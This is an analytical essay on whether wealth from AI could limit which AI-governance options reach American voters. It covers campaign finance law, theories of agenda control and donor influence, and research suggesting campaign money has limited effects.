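# How wealth from AI could limit the policy choices that reach voters

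## How a policy option reaches voters, and where money enters

Voters in a representative democracy choose among candidates, party platforms and, in some places, ballot measures that other people have put before them. These options are the menu of choices. A voter who wants strict rules for artificial intelligence can vote for them only if some candidate, party or measure offers them. If none does, the voter can pick the nearest alternative or stay at home, and the election result will not show that the voter wanted strict rules.

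Putting a policy option before voters costs money, and AI may change who has the money. If machines take over much of today's paid work, a larger share of national income may go to the machines' owners. Those owners would then have more to spend on politics while governments are deciding how to regulate and tax them. Some ways of governing AI might then never reach voters. Most of the relevant research comes from the United States, where candidates for national office rely almost entirely on private money, so its findings may not apply to countries with tighter rules on political money.

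### Three kinds of influence

A menu effect is a change in which options reach voters. For example, a politician who favours licensing AI companies might decide not to run, or might run but drop the idea before the campaign starts. Persuasion, the aim of most campaign advertising, changes how people vote among the options they already have. Lobbying targets officials once they hold office and doesn't require an election.

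Arguments about political money often treat these three effects as one. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), a report from an American group that campaigns for tighter rules, attributes all three to super PACs, the committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. It claims that their spending can determine who is able to mount a campaign, who wins a close race and how the winner later votes on a bill. Each claim needs its own evidence. A study that finds advertisements barely move votes may still reveal little about menu effects, because its data leave out people who never ran. When a legislature rejects a popular bill, that is evidence about how legislators act, but voters may still have had plenty of candidates who promised to pass it.

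### What could be on the menu

The main proposals for governing AI are these:

- Federal preemption: Congress would pass a national law that overrides state laws on AI, with or without strong national rules to replace them.
- Disclosure and incident reporting: companies would publish how they manage risks and tell the government when something goes seriously wrong.
- Audits or licensing: outside inspectors would check companies and their models, or a company would need a permit before releasing its most capable ones.
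- Liability: people who suffer harm from an AI system could sue the firm that built or deployed it.
- Limits on capability, or a pause: governments would forbid systems above some level of ability, or halt development for a time.
- Data-centre moratoria: a town, county or state would stop approving new data centres.
- Taxes on capital or wealth: the state would take a larger share of owners' profits or fortunes, and could spread the gains from automation more widely.
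- Public ownership: the state or a public fund would own AI companies, shares in them, or the computers they run on.

Some of these options have already become law. California's governor signed SB 53, a disclosure law, in September 2025 (Klaus, Singer and Baldassare, 2025, *AI’s New Test on California’s Direct Democracy*), and New York has since passed the RAISE Act, which includes reporting duties for AI companies. Republicans in Congress have tried several times to pass preemption and failed, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026), and it is also the main point of dispute between the two largest AI-funded political groups. The Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed building data centres in their own area.

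An option can be missing from the menu for reasons other than money. A pause in AI development, for example, might be missing because few voters want one or because nobody has worked out how to enforce it. To establish a menu effect, a researcher has to show that the option would have reached voters if the money had been distributed differently.

### The American rules on political money

Congress tightened campaign law after the Watergate scandal. From 1974 it limited both what people could give to campaigns and what campaigns and outsiders could spend. In 1976 the Supreme Court kept the limits on contributions but struck down most of the limits on spending, according to a summary of *Buckley v. Valeo* by the Federal Election Commission, which administers these laws. The justices reasoned that a large gift to a candidate may buy a favour. They saw less of that danger when people spend money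 on their own advertisements without coordinating with the candidate, and held that capping such spending directly reduces the amount of political speech. The ruling also allowed candidates to spend as much of their own money as they like.

Defenders of the spending limits argued that they evened out candidates' resources. The Court answered that a ceiling might handicap a candidate who started without a well-known name. That answer deserves some weight because spending limits can also reduce the policy options that reach voters. A newcomer with an unfamiliar idea may need to spend more than an incumbent to be heard.

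In 2010, *Citizens United v. FEC* extended the freedom to spend to corporations and unions. An earlier ruling had let governments restrict corporate political spending because of the "corrosive and distorting effects" of great corporate wealth. According to the FEC, the Court rejected that reason and held that independent spending does not give rise to corruption. It left in place the ban on corporate contributions to candidates. Two months later, a federal appeals court went further, ruling in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC* that Congress could not limit contributions to groups that only spend independently. The Congressional Research Service's *The State of Campaign Finance Policy* (2025) describes how super PACs grew out of that decision.

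Most recently, on 30 June 2026, the Court ended the limits on what parties may spend in coordination with their own candidates. The national party's limit had been $65,300 for most House nominees. In *NRSC v. FEC*, a law firm's briefing on the ruling, Hong, Ricciardelli and colleagues (2026) expect super PACs to stay popular because parties still face caps on what each donor may give them and still cannot take corporate money. The Court's reasoning may matter more than the result. According to the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026), the government may limit campaign money only to prevent corruption or the appearance of it, in the narrow sense of a contribution exchanged for an official act, and no longer to prevent "undue influence". Congress therefore seems unable to cap political spending merely because it narrows what voters can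 choose. This doctrine does not treat donors as corrupt if they scare candidates away from an idea without making a deal with any of them.

The figures below come from the FEC's *Understanding ways to support federal candidates* and the Congressional Research Service. They apply to federal elections in 2025–26; states set their own rules for state offices.

| Where the money goes | Most that one person may give | Corporate money? | Donors public? | May it plan spending with the candidate? |
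|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate's campaign | $3,500 per election | No | Yes, above $200 | It is the candidate's own |
| National party committee | $44,300 a year, plus $132,900 a year for each special account | No | Yes, above $200 | Yes, without limit since June 2026 |
| Super PAC | No limit | Yes | Yes, above $200 | No |
| Political nonprofit | No limit | Yes | Mostly not | No |

In 2014 the Supreme Court removed the cap on how much a donor can give to all candidates combined. A donor can also give one party's national committees up to $1,063,200 a year by contributing the maximum to each of their accounts.

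The nonprofits in the last row are mostly "social welfare" groups, which tax law allows to campaign as long as elections are not their primary purpose. They do not publicly report their donors, as the Congressional Research Service's *Candidates, Groups, and the Campaign Finance Environment* (2016) notes, though they must name people who gave specifically towards an election advertisement. A nonprofit can also give to a super PAC, whose filing then lists the nonprofit but not the nonprofit's own donors.

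Everything in the table depends on the distinction between independent and coordinated spending, which is poorly enforced. Proving coordination requires meeting a three-part test, which the Congressional Research Service calls difficult in practice. Throughout the 2026 campaign, the FEC could not approve any enforcement action. It needs four commissioners to do so and has two, according to *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (Greenwood, 2026). More than 300 cases are waiting, and nearly a third of them are close to the five-year deadline for bringing them. A Senate committee advanced two nominees on 1 December, enough to restore the quorum if the full Senate confirms them.

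### One option on its way to the ballot

Take licensing as the example: a company would need a government permit before it released its most capable models.

Someone first has to draft the policy option. A licensing proposal, for example, has to specify which models need a permit, which agency grants it and what happens to a firm that ignores the rule. Lawyers and policy researchers do this work, and whoever pays their salaries has some say over which ideas get drafted. Private funding is only one way drafts get written, though. Klaus and colleagues trace California's SB 53 to a report by academic experts whom the state had asked for guidance.

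Then a candidate or party has to adopt the proposal. Money can influence that decision without being spent. A candidate who expects a super PAC to attack supporters of licensing may leave licensing out of the platform, and one who expects help may include it. Campaign accounts record neither decision, which makes this stage one of the hardest to study. Some people who would have championed licensing will decide not to run. The term "candidate filtering" covers all the selection by donors, parties and the candidates themselves before anyone votes.

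Those who do run need early money, raised before most voters are paying attention. It pays for staff, an office and the first advertisements, and party officials and reporters often treat it as a sign of who is serious. To raise $1 million for a primary, the contest in which a party's supporters choose its nominee, a candidate needs at least 286 people who each give the legal maximum of $3,500. Donors may give another $3,500 for the general election, but the FEC's *Contribution limits* says that a candidate who loses the primary must refund or reassign that second sum, so it is risky to spend early. The limit favours candidates who know a few hundred prosperous people or are rich enough to pay for themselves. It also stops a single billionaire, including one whose wealth comes from AI, from financing another person's campaign directly. A super PAC cannot give money to the campaign either,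 but the same billionaire can give it $50 million to advertise in support of the candidate.

Outside groups can spend unlimited amounts on a primary, in which relatively few people vote. Many American districts lean so heavily to one party that the primary effectively decides who takes the seat. The same spending can have both a persuasion effect and a menu effect. If an advertisement persuades enough primary voters to reject the pro-licensing candidate, people who vote only in November can no longer choose licensing.

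By the general election, the candidates are fixed and money is used mostly to persuade voters. A nominee can still soften a position under pressure, and parties may now have more ways to apply that pressure. Since the June ruling, a party committee can pay for unlimited advertising planned with a nominee, and it can choose which nominees to help.

Even if candidates who support licensing win seats, it would still need a majority in the legislature and usually an executive's signature. Lobbyists concentrate on this stage. California legislators passed an earlier and much-disputed AI safety bill, SB 1047, in August 2024, and the governor vetoed it the next month. In New York, CNBC reports, Governor Kathy Hochul pressed lawmakers to weaken the RAISE Act's reporting requirements and penalties before it became law. Neither case proves that money caused the outcome. But both legislatures had already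 backed stronger rules, so whatever stopped those rules influenced officials after the elections.

### The ballot initiative

In about half the American states, citizens can bypass candidates by writing a law, collecting signatures and putting it to voters as an initiative. National law can't be made this way, so an initiative could set up licensing in one state at most.

Most ballot initiatives proposed in California never reach voters. Sponsors first send their text to the state for an official title and summary. For a new law on the November 2026 ballot, they then had six months to collect signatures from 546,651 registered voters. Klaus and colleagues report that people have submitted 2,152 initiatives since the process began in 1911, and that 19% gathered enough signatures to qualify. Voters passed 35% of the 401 that reached the ballot, which is roughly 140 laws, or about one for every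 fifteen attempts. Some of the sponsors who fell short of the signature requirement surely had little support. Others presumably lacked the money, since campaigns commonly pay people to collect signatures and the price rises when many measures are competing for them.

Once a measure qualifies, the spending goes toward persuading voters. Opponents start with an advantage because Californians who are unsure tend to vote no. Sponsors can also compete with each other, as OpenAI and the advocacy group Common Sense Media did when they filed rival measures on AI chatbots in late 2025. If two conflicting measures pass, the one with more votes becomes law, so an industry that fears a strict measure has a reason to sponsor a milder one.

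A measure may not reach voters even after it has qualified. For about a decade, California has let sponsors withdraw an initiative before the election, which gives them time to strike a deal with the legislature. Anyone who can afford to gather the signatures can therefore use an initiative to bargain with legislators, whether or not the public votes on it.

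## The view that donors choose before voters do

Californians vote only on initiatives that someone has qualified for the ballot. Some political scientists and lawyers think American elections in general work similarly. In their view, people with money decide which candidates and ideas go forward, and voters choose among those that remain. Donors can therefore shape the result without bribing officials or changing any voter's mind. The idea is older than super PACs, and its best-known early statement had little to do with campaign money.

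### Issues that never come up

Around 1960, American social scientists disagreed about who ran American towns. Sociologists tended to find a small elite in charge. Political scientists of the "pluralist" school studied who got their way in particular decisions, and found power spread widely. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that this method captures only one of two ways people exercise power. People can win a public fight, but they can also uphold values and procedures that keep an issue from becoming public at all, which may leave no decision to study.

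One of Bachrach and Baratz's examples comes from the political scientist Robert Dahl's study of New Haven, Connecticut. Dahl judged influence partly by how often someone pushed a policy through or vetoed one. A citizens' commission called the CAC did neither with the mayor's proposals, so Dahl thought it had almost no power. But he also noticed that the mayor was very good at guessing what the commission would accept. Bachrach and Baratz thought it just as plausible that the commission was powerful enough that the mayor never proposed anything it would dislike.

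A year later, *Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) gave the name "nondecision-making" to the practice of confining politics to "safe" issues. One objection is that nobody can observe something that didn't happen. Bachrach and Baratz replied that a researcher can observe the grievances people hold in private and the rules and attitudes that keep people from raising them. They pointed to a study of a small town, given the name Springdale, where school administrators had serious complaints. The administrators kept quiet without being ordered to, because they knew that rural values prevailed, that the town settled its business by unanimous vote, and that few professionals held leading posts.

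Bachrach and Baratz say power is exercised only when someone gives way to avoid a sanction, so a politician who drops a proposal because a donor had the better argument has not yielded to power by their definition. They also recognize that someone may defer by mistake to a wish the other party doesn't hold or a threat it would never carry out. For example, a candidate might drop an AI licensing proposal for fear of attacks from a super PAC that had not planned any. Voters would then have fewer options even though no donor had decided to remove one.

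Geoffrey Debnam complained in *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) that the concept of nondecisions does not separate covert control by particular people from a general bias that nobody directs. This makes it hard to blame money for a policy's absence. Public ownership of AI companies, for example, might be missing from American platforms because donors warned candidates off it, or because few American politicians consider it a serious possibility.

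### Parties that depend on investors

The political scientist Thomas Ferguson put money at the centre of the argument. As a graduate student at Princeton in the 1970s, he distrusted the fashionable models of elections, in which parties compete for the median voter, whose views lie in the middle of the electorate. He found a memorandum in a university archive of a 1933 conversation between President Franklin Roosevelt and Ivy Lee, a public-relations adviser to the Rockefellers. After years of further reading, he concluded that business leaders had played a much larger part in making New Deal policy than historians had recognised. He tells this story in *The Origins of the Investment Theory of Party Competition*, an essay for the Institute for New Economic Thinking.

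The theory starts from the premise that following the issues, organising and running candidates take more time and money than most people can spare. Citizens can pool their time and money through unions, neighbourhood groups or cooperatives, provided that the members control and fund these organisations. Where such organisations are weak, the parties come to depend on "investors", Ferguson's term for the groups that can afford political activity, and an appeal that nobody will finance never reaches the public.

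Investors often disagree. A firm that depends on exports wants free trade, for example, while one that faces cheap imports may not, and the two may back different parties. Ferguson accepts that these splits can give voters real choices. But the central principle of his book *Golden Rule*, as quoted in Michael Munger's review for the Independent Institute, is that parties do not compete on any issue affecting a vital interest that all major investors share. Ferguson thinks only a mass movement with its own money can give voters a choice on such an issue, and he sees little sign of one in the United States. Organised labour supplied about 7% of the roughly $8 billion spent in the 2016 election.

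Ferguson, Paul Jorgensen and Jie Chen also compared the Democrats' share of the money in each congressional race with the party's result. The relationship was close to a straight line in every election from 1980 to 2022. This could be because popular candidates attract more money, but Ferguson says that tests using betting odds rule this out as the main explanation. Even if he is right, the comparison covers only candidates who were already on the ballot.

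Munger's main objection, which is harder to answer, is that a follower of Ferguson can say the investors got what they wanted whether policy changes or stays the same. Nobody can observe how the election would have gone if other people had held the money. Munger still admires the book and thinks Ferguson is right to ask where the choices on the ballot come from.

*A Theory of Political Parties* (2012) presents a related theory about organised groups of any kind, not just investors. In this theory, the groups get their way inside an "electoral blind spot", where voters can't reliably tell what position a party has taken or how well it has performed. Competition for votes still forces the groups to give voters something. This suggests that donors have the most influence over questions that few voters follow.

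### The money primary

Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, gave the argument its most popular form. *On What Being a (Small r) Republican Means* (Lessig, 2013) describes an imaginary country called Lesterland, which has 311 million people, 144,000 of them named Lester. Everyone can vote in the general election, but only Lesters can vote in an earlier one. Candidates must do extremely well in the Lesters' election to reach the general election, though they don't have to win it. Lessig argues that the United States has the same system, with campaign donors as the Lesters. In 2010, about 0.05% of Americans gave the legal maximum to at least one candidate for Congress.

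Americans often call this earlier contest the money primary. Lessig's *In Washington, money talks louder than ordinary Americans* (2015) calls it the "Green Primary", after the "White Primary" of 1920s Texas. Black Texans could in theory vote in the general election, but state law barred them from the Democratic primary, where voters picked the party's candidates.

The argument depends on how much time candidates spend raising money, which Lessig puts at between 30% and 70%. He says that they develop a sixth sense for which positions will bring in money, and adjust their views accordingly, "not on issues 1–10, but on issues 11–1,000". Whether a data centre is built near people's homes may well be among the first ten issues in some districts, but the details of what a company must report after an accident are surely not. If Lessig is right, donors have more room to shape candidates' views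 on those details.

Lessig calls the result "dependence corruption" because the framers of the US Constitution wanted representatives to depend on the people alone, but these representatives also depend on donors. This kind of corruption falls outside the Supreme Court's definition. Lessig proposes enlarging the donor electorate by giving every voter a $50 voucher to donate to candidates who accept only vouchers and small contributions. The vouchers would total about $7 billion, compared with the $1.8 billion that congressional campaigns raised and spent in 2010.

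Super PACs, by contrast, draw much of their money from a few donors. When Lessig spoke in September 2012, 47 people had given 42% of the super PAC money in that year's presidential race. In *We Don't Need to End Citizens United to Rein in Super PACs* (2026), Lessig argues that in *SpeechNow*, the decision that allowed these committees, the appeals court misapplied the Supreme Court's reasoning.

Critics have disputed how much weight Lessig gives to money. Writing in the *Harvard Law Review* in 2012, the election lawyer Richard Hasen traced the deadlock in Washington to partisan media and the realignment of the parties in the South after the civil rights movement. He also doubted that money could be the main obstacle to both the left's agenda and the right's. This is a good argument about why Congress passes so little, but it doesn't address who runs for Congress or what policies they offer.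 *Lessig's Republic, Lost*, Crooked Timber's review of Lessig's book, describes economic inequality as the deeper problem. If so, a large AI fortune might still have political influence in a country that funded campaigns with vouchers.

Rich candidates who pay for their own campaigns provide a partial test of this view, because they don't need donors. Kamarck and Muchnick (2025), in *Are the very rich taking over American politics?*, counted 183 candidates for federal office who put more than $1 million of their own money into their campaigns between 2018 and 2024. Only 33 (18%) won. David Trone, a Democratic congressman from Maryland, spent almost $63 million in 2024 and lost his primary by ten points. So voters do reject rich candidates. But Lessig claims only that money gets a candidate into contention, and these candidates could pay for that themselves. The figures also don't measure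 how many people without money never ran.

### The argument applied to AI

The Campaign Legal Center made this argument about AI in a September 2026 report, five weeks before the midterm elections. It counted more than $180 million that AI developers and a few individuals had given to industry-affiliated super PACs and nonprofits. The donors include OpenAI and Anthropic, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. According to the report, they are following the cryptocurrency industry's example by backing sympathetic candidates of either party, so that the AI industry's preferences dominate what candidates and officials think about. Other people's concerns, such as job losses or threats to privacy, are then "drowned out".

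*The New Political Kingmakers*, by Move to Amend, another campaign group, suggests that candidates may soften their positions in advance to win the industry's help or escape its attacks. This would be an example of what Bachrach and Baratz called an anticipated reaction. The $180 million total shows that donors could afford to make such threats, but to confirm that candidates react this way, someone would have to find some who changed their position or stayed out of a race for that reason.

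The Campaign Legal Center also groups the donors together as "Big AI", although the two largest AI-funded political groups disagree about federal preemption. If donors fight each other over an option, voters may hear more about it.

Bachrach and Baratz expected that once a suppressed issue surfaced, its opponents would have to fight it directly and in the open. If donors spend heavily and openly on fights over AI regulation, the issue may therefore have already reached voters. Nobody would need to spend money opposing the options that donors have most successfully kept from voters.

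### One proposal against the status quo

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models what happens when one party controls the options voters get, as with school budgets and other local spending. An official, the "agenda setter", proposes a budget, and voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending falls back to a level set by law, which may be zero. Voters who think the budget is too large may still approve it because they think the alternative is worse.

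The same reasoning applies to a setter who wants less than the voters do. In a made-up example, AI rules range in strictness from 0 to 100, the status quo is 0, and the median voter wants 60. Everyone votes for whichever option is closer to their own ideal. The setter knows what voters want and makes only one proposal.

Suppose the setter offers 10. The median voter is 50 points away from that proposal but 60 points away from the status quo, and so votes yes. So does everyone else who wants rules stricter than 5. The proposal passes, although at least half the voters want rules of 60 or more. A setter who preferred strict rules could offer 100, which would also pass because it is only 40 points from the median voter's ideal. The same electorate would approve very weak rules or the strictest possible ones, depending on who wrote the proposal.

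If someone else puts a proposal of 60 on the ballot, everyone who wants more than 35 prefers it to the setter's proposal of 10, which loses in a vote between the two. The setter had won only because voters had no better option. Romer and Rosenthal compare the setter to a monopolist protected by "barriers to entry" and suggest that the model also fits California's initiatives, because putting up an alternative costs so much.

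The result also depends on what happens after a no vote. If existing state laws stood at 50 and would remain in force, an offer of 10 would fail, and only proposals between 50 and 70 could pass. Whoever controls the proposal would therefore want the alternative to be as bad as possible for voters.

Before 1987, an Oregon school district whose voters rejected its tax proposal often faced a fall-back budget of zero or close to it. From 1987 to 1990, the state guaranteed at least the previous year's spending. *The twilight of the setter?*, by Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, found that this guarantee sharply reduced officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with something worse.

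So control of the agenda can change results, at least where one official writes the only proposal. Elections for office are much less structured. In *The Setter Model*, Rosenthal (2012) warned that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. Lupia (1992) relaxed some of that structure with a model in which ballot access is costly and voters are unsure what the setter wants, though endorsements they trust can help them. In this model, initiatives serve the majority under some conditions and well-organised minorities under others.

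Repeated votes may not weaken an agenda setter who keeps the sole power to make proposals. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, modelled a setter who makes a series of proposals, each put to a vote against the winner of the previous one. In their model, if the range of possible policies is rich enough, the setter gets her favourite outcome from any starting point, even when legislators look ahead to later votes.

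### Many donors or few

No American donor has a monopoly over proposals, so the effect of concentrated wealth is less obvious than in the setter model. It depends on whether donors mainly help policy options reach voters or block them. The probabilities in this second illustration are also invented.

Suppose that a policy option reaches voters if at least one donor is willing to pay for it, and that each of *n* donors is willing with probability 0.2, independently of the others. The chance that all of them refuse is (1 − 0.2)ⁿ, so the chance that the option reaches voters is 1 − (1 − 0.2)ⁿ. That is 89% with ten donors and 36% with two.

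Now suppose the option will reach voters unless a donor blocks it, for example by threatening to pay for attacks on any candidate who adopts it. Each donor does this with probability 0.1, again independently. With n donors, the option reaches voters with probability (1 − 0.1)ⁿ, which is 35% for ten donors and 81% for two. Here concentration gives voters more options, because fewer people hold a veto.

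Real donors can back a policy option or block it, and an option may need at least one backer and no blockers to reach voters. If each of n donors independently backs the option with probability 0.2, blocks it with probability 0.1 and otherwise ignores it, the chance that it meets this condition is 0.9ⁿ − 0.7ⁿ. That is 32% with two donors, 42% with five and 32% again with ten.

| Number of donors | Any one can enable it | Any one can block it | It needs a backer and no blocker |
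|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 90% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 81% | 32% |
| 5 | 67% | 59% | 42% |
| 10 | 89% | 35% | 32% |

The assumption most likely to fail is that donors choose independently. AI investors read the same news, often own shares in the same companies, and would mostly pay more under a tax on capital. If donors always made the same choice, they would count as one, and the first row of the table would apply however many there were. Ferguson's principle describes a different problem, in which every donor is reluctant. If each of ten independent donors had only a 1% chance of backing an option, the chance that at least one would back it would be about 10%.

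Donors' motives may affect how much they agree. On a Harvard Kennedy School podcast in early 2025, the political theorist Archon Fung distinguished rich people who spend to defend their business interests from those who have their own ideas of how society should look. Owners defending their profits will probably agree about taxes, but the second group could disagree about almost anything, including whether to build more powerful AI.

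The illustration also assumes that each donor behaves the same way as the number of donors falls. But two people with the money that ten used to have might each pay for more options, or threaten more candidates, than they did before. The enabling case applies better to super PACs and ballot initiatives than to direct contributions, which the law caps.

### What would count for and against the view

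If donors do choose first, some widely supported options should be missing from platforms and ballots, mostly those that major donors are united against. For AI, the most likely are higher taxes on capital and public ownership, which threaten nearly every large owner. Voters should hear more about preemption, because AI donors are divided over it. We should also expect candidates, before the primary, to drop or soften positions that donors dislike, and to do so more often on technical questions than on ones voters follow closely. The missing options should appear more often where unions, small donors or public funds can pay for a campaign.

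It would count against the view if candidates who defy the major donors' shared interests entered races and raised enough money to compete as often as similar candidates who don't. The view would also be weaker if places with more widely spread campaign funding offered voters much the same choices, or if the missing options were unpopular once people understood what they involved. Researchers would need to say in advance which options the donors oppose. Otherwise Munger's objection would apply, because they could explain any platform afterwards as the one donors wanted.

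Research on early money is directly relevant to these predictions because it tracks who enters a race and who can afford to stay in. Lessig also cites Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, who found that average Americans have almost no independent influence on policy. But their study covers what government did, which may differ from what candidates offered.

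## The view that campaign money buys little

If donors could decide what reaches voters, they should be spending heavily for such valuable power, but American companies have historically given very little. The economist Gordon Tullock pointed this out in 1972, when campaigns cost about $200 million and the government's decisions were worth hundreds of billions. *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) found that the gap persisted. In 2000, defence firms and people associated with them gave $13.2 million to candidates and parties, while the government spent about $134 billion on defence contracts.

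In the most extreme case, by one estimate, $192,000 in contributions from the sugar industry saved its subsidy in a 1985 vote. The subsidy was worth more than $5 billion to the industry over five years. If contributions really earned such returns, other companies should have rushed to make them. But 40% of the 500 largest American companies had no political action committee, or PAC, which collects donations from a firm's managers and passes limited sums to candidates. The law let a PAC give a candidate $10,000 over two years, but the average gift was $1,700, so the limits weren't holding these donors back.

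### Looking for the return

Ansolabehere and colleagues reviewed nearly 40 studies that compared PAC contributions with votes in Congress. In about three-quarters of the estimates, money had no statistically significant effect or seemed to reduce support for the donor's position. They then tested the House of Representatives from 1978 to 1994, using scores from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that show how often each member voted with it on a scale from 0 to 100. In the simplest comparison, an extra $60,000 from corporate PACs was associated with a rise of at most 2 points, compared with more than 30 points when a Republican replaced a Democrat.

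Even the 2-point estimate may be too high, since PACs tend to give to legislators who already agree with them. The effect disappeared when the researchers followed the same legislators over time, as the contributions they received rose and fell.

This is good evidence that contributions rarely change a sitting legislator's vote. The 30-point gap between the parties is less reassuring, because it means a donor who could influence who gets elected would gain far more than one who tried to buy votes in Congress. Ansolabehere and colleagues answer that elections are expensive to influence, because an extra $100,000 probably shifted a typical House race by no more than one percentage point. Each firm also has a reason to let others in its industry pay.

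Other researchers have looked for the return in share prices. Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch found in *Quid Pro Quo?* that firms do not benefit, on average, when a candidate they funded wins. Their data cover more than 2,800 corporations and almost 19,000 races between 1980 and 2010, according to the Public Affairs Council's *No PAC Money Quid Pro Quo* (2021). But Akey (2013), in *Valuing Changes in Political Networks*, found a benefit in close special elections, which fill seats vacated between regular elections. Firms that had backed the winner did better than firms that had backed the loser, by 1.7% to 6.8% of their value.

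Neither comparison could detect a menu effect. If donors had persuaded both candidates to drop a tax on capital, firms would benefit whoever won, and the winner's backers would have no advantage over the loser's. *Campaign Finance Regulations and the Return on Investment from Contributions* comes closer because it examines decisions that changed what companies could give. Those decisions affected hundreds of millions of dollars in corporate giving but had no apparent effect on the share prices of the firms concerned. Investors apparently did not think the right to give was worth much, though they may also have expected companies to find other ways to give.

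### Giving as a form of participation

Ansolabehere and colleagues think most donors don't give as an investment, which would explain why people contribute even if the returns are poor. Individuals supplied nearly $2.4 billion of the roughly $3 billion raised for the 2000 elections. About 21 million people gave, and the average was around $115, too little for anyone to expect a favourable regulation in return. The researchers think people give because they care about politics, enjoy it, or have a friend who asked, much as they give to charity.

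Rich people seem to behave similarly. The researchers found that 94 top executives at 12 large corporations gave about 0.05% of their pay to politics, close to the 0.04% of national income that all Americans together spent on campaigns. In elections for state governor from 1976 to 2000, campaign spending rose roughly in proportion to incomes. Once the researchers had accounted for income, the size of the state's budget made no difference to campaign spending, although a bigger budget should have attracted more donors who give in the hope of a return.

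This explanation weakens the idea that donors buy policy, but it doesn't remove the worry about AI fortunes. People whose incomes soar may give much more without expecting anything in return, and candidates may still adapt to these donors' preferences. Ansolabehere and colleagues suggest that contributions might act like "weighted votes". They also thought that small donors protected everyone else, because politicians who can raise money from millions of people don't need any particular interest group. They warned that interest groups could matter more if individuals gave less.

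That protection looks weaker now than it did in 2003. PACs spent about $20 million on independent campaigning in the 2000 elections, and super PACs did not exist. The Campaign Legal Center counted nine times that amount in AI money alone, most of it from a handful of companies and people.

### What campaigning does to votes

Money might still matter if advertising changed enough votes. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 field experiments and added nine of their own. In a typical experiment, a real campaign contacts a random group of voters by mail, phone or at the door, and researchers compare their choices with those of similar voters it didn't contact. An opponent who doesn't know which voters are in which group can't cancel out the effect by answering the campaign's messages.

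Kalla and Broockman's best guess was that campaign contact in the last two months before a general election persuades about one voter in 800. The most optimistic reading of the evidence put it at one in 175. The figures below, in percentage points, come from an earlier version of their paper (Kalla and Broockman 2017) and leave out the nine new experiments.

| Type of election | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
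|---|---|---|
| General election, last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| Ballot measure | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |
| Primary | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |

Kalla and Broockman attribute the difference to party labels. Most voters in a general election know which party they prefer, and a leaflet won't change that. In a primary all the candidates belong to the same party, and a ballot measure usually has no party label, so voters start with less information and a campaign can tell them more.

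One of their own experiments fits this explanation. In the 2015 Democratic primary for mayor of Philadelphia, a canvassing group raised support for its candidate by about 11 points among the people it spoke to. In the last week of the campaign the estimate was still 9 points, though it was too imprecise to rule out zero. In the group's randomised experiments close to the 2016 general election, its visits had no measurable effect on average.

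The best evidence for the sceptics comes from general elections, when the candidates have already been chosen. Primaries help decide who those candidates are, and the evidence on primaries is thinner. Kalla and Broockman describe the effects in primaries as clear, but the confidence interval in their table includes zero, and the seven estimates behind it range from 0.4 points for automated calls to 42 for visits by the candidate. The result for ballot measures is firmer. An effect of 3 points among the voters a campaign reaches could decide a close vote on AI, but only after someone had paid to get the measure onto the ballot.

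Few of the experiments test television or digital advertising, where much of the money goes. Most measure a single contact, so they could miss small effects that add up over many contacts. The experiments also take the candidates and their positions as given, as Kalla and Broockman acknowledge.

### Why win rates mislead

Political groups often announce how many of their candidates won, but that number doesn't show whether their money made a difference. A group that backs 90 safe incumbents, each with a 98% chance of winning, and ten candidates in even races can expect about 93 victories out of 100 even if its money does nothing. A group that backs ten outsiders and doubles each one's chance of winning from 10% to 20% can still expect to lose about eight of the ten races.

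Real donors often behave like the first group. Ansolabehere and colleagues report that gifts from business PACs rise with a candidate's odds of winning. *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (Chamon and Kaplan, 2013) reports that in House elections from 1984 to 1990, candidates who won more than 60% of the vote received an average total of about $182,000 from PACs that gave to both parties, while those who got less than 40% received about $3,000. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war in a Manhattan congressional race* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that AI-funded groups have also mostly supported incumbents. Their win rates in 2026 therefore need the same caution.

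The bias can also make money look less effective than it is, because candidates raise more when they are at risk of losing. In the 1990s, House races decided by less than 5 points cost about $1.3 million on average, and those decided by more than 30 points cost about $400,000. An incumbent who spends heavily and barely wins might have lost without the money, even though the raw figures make the spending look harmful.

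Returns to spending probably diminish too, because the first advertisements tell voters who the candidate is and later ones mostly repeat it. If, hypothetically, each doubling of a campaign's budget added 2 points to its vote share, going from $50,000 to $100,000 would add 2 points, but the same $50,000 would add only about 0.03 points for a candidate who already had $5 million. A study of well-funded nominees could therefore correctly find that extra money hardly matters for them, but that finding would not show how much it helps an unknown newcomer.

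### Issues that voters notice

Business may have more influence on some issues than on others. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper compared the rules on company takeovers in four countries. *Quiet politics* (2011), Understanding Society's review of his book, explains that business leaders generally got the rules they preferred because takeovers belonged to "quiet politics", which few voters follow. *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (2012), the concluding chapter of Culpepper's book, argues that "business power goes down as political salience goes up", where salience means how much the public cares about an issue.

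Culpepper argues that voters can follow only a few issues at a time, and that politicians worry about the ones they think voters are watching. On other issues, officials defer to experts, many of whom work for the companies concerned. Companies can therefore get the policies they want without donating to campaigns, so the argument supports scepticism about donations without implying that business is weak.

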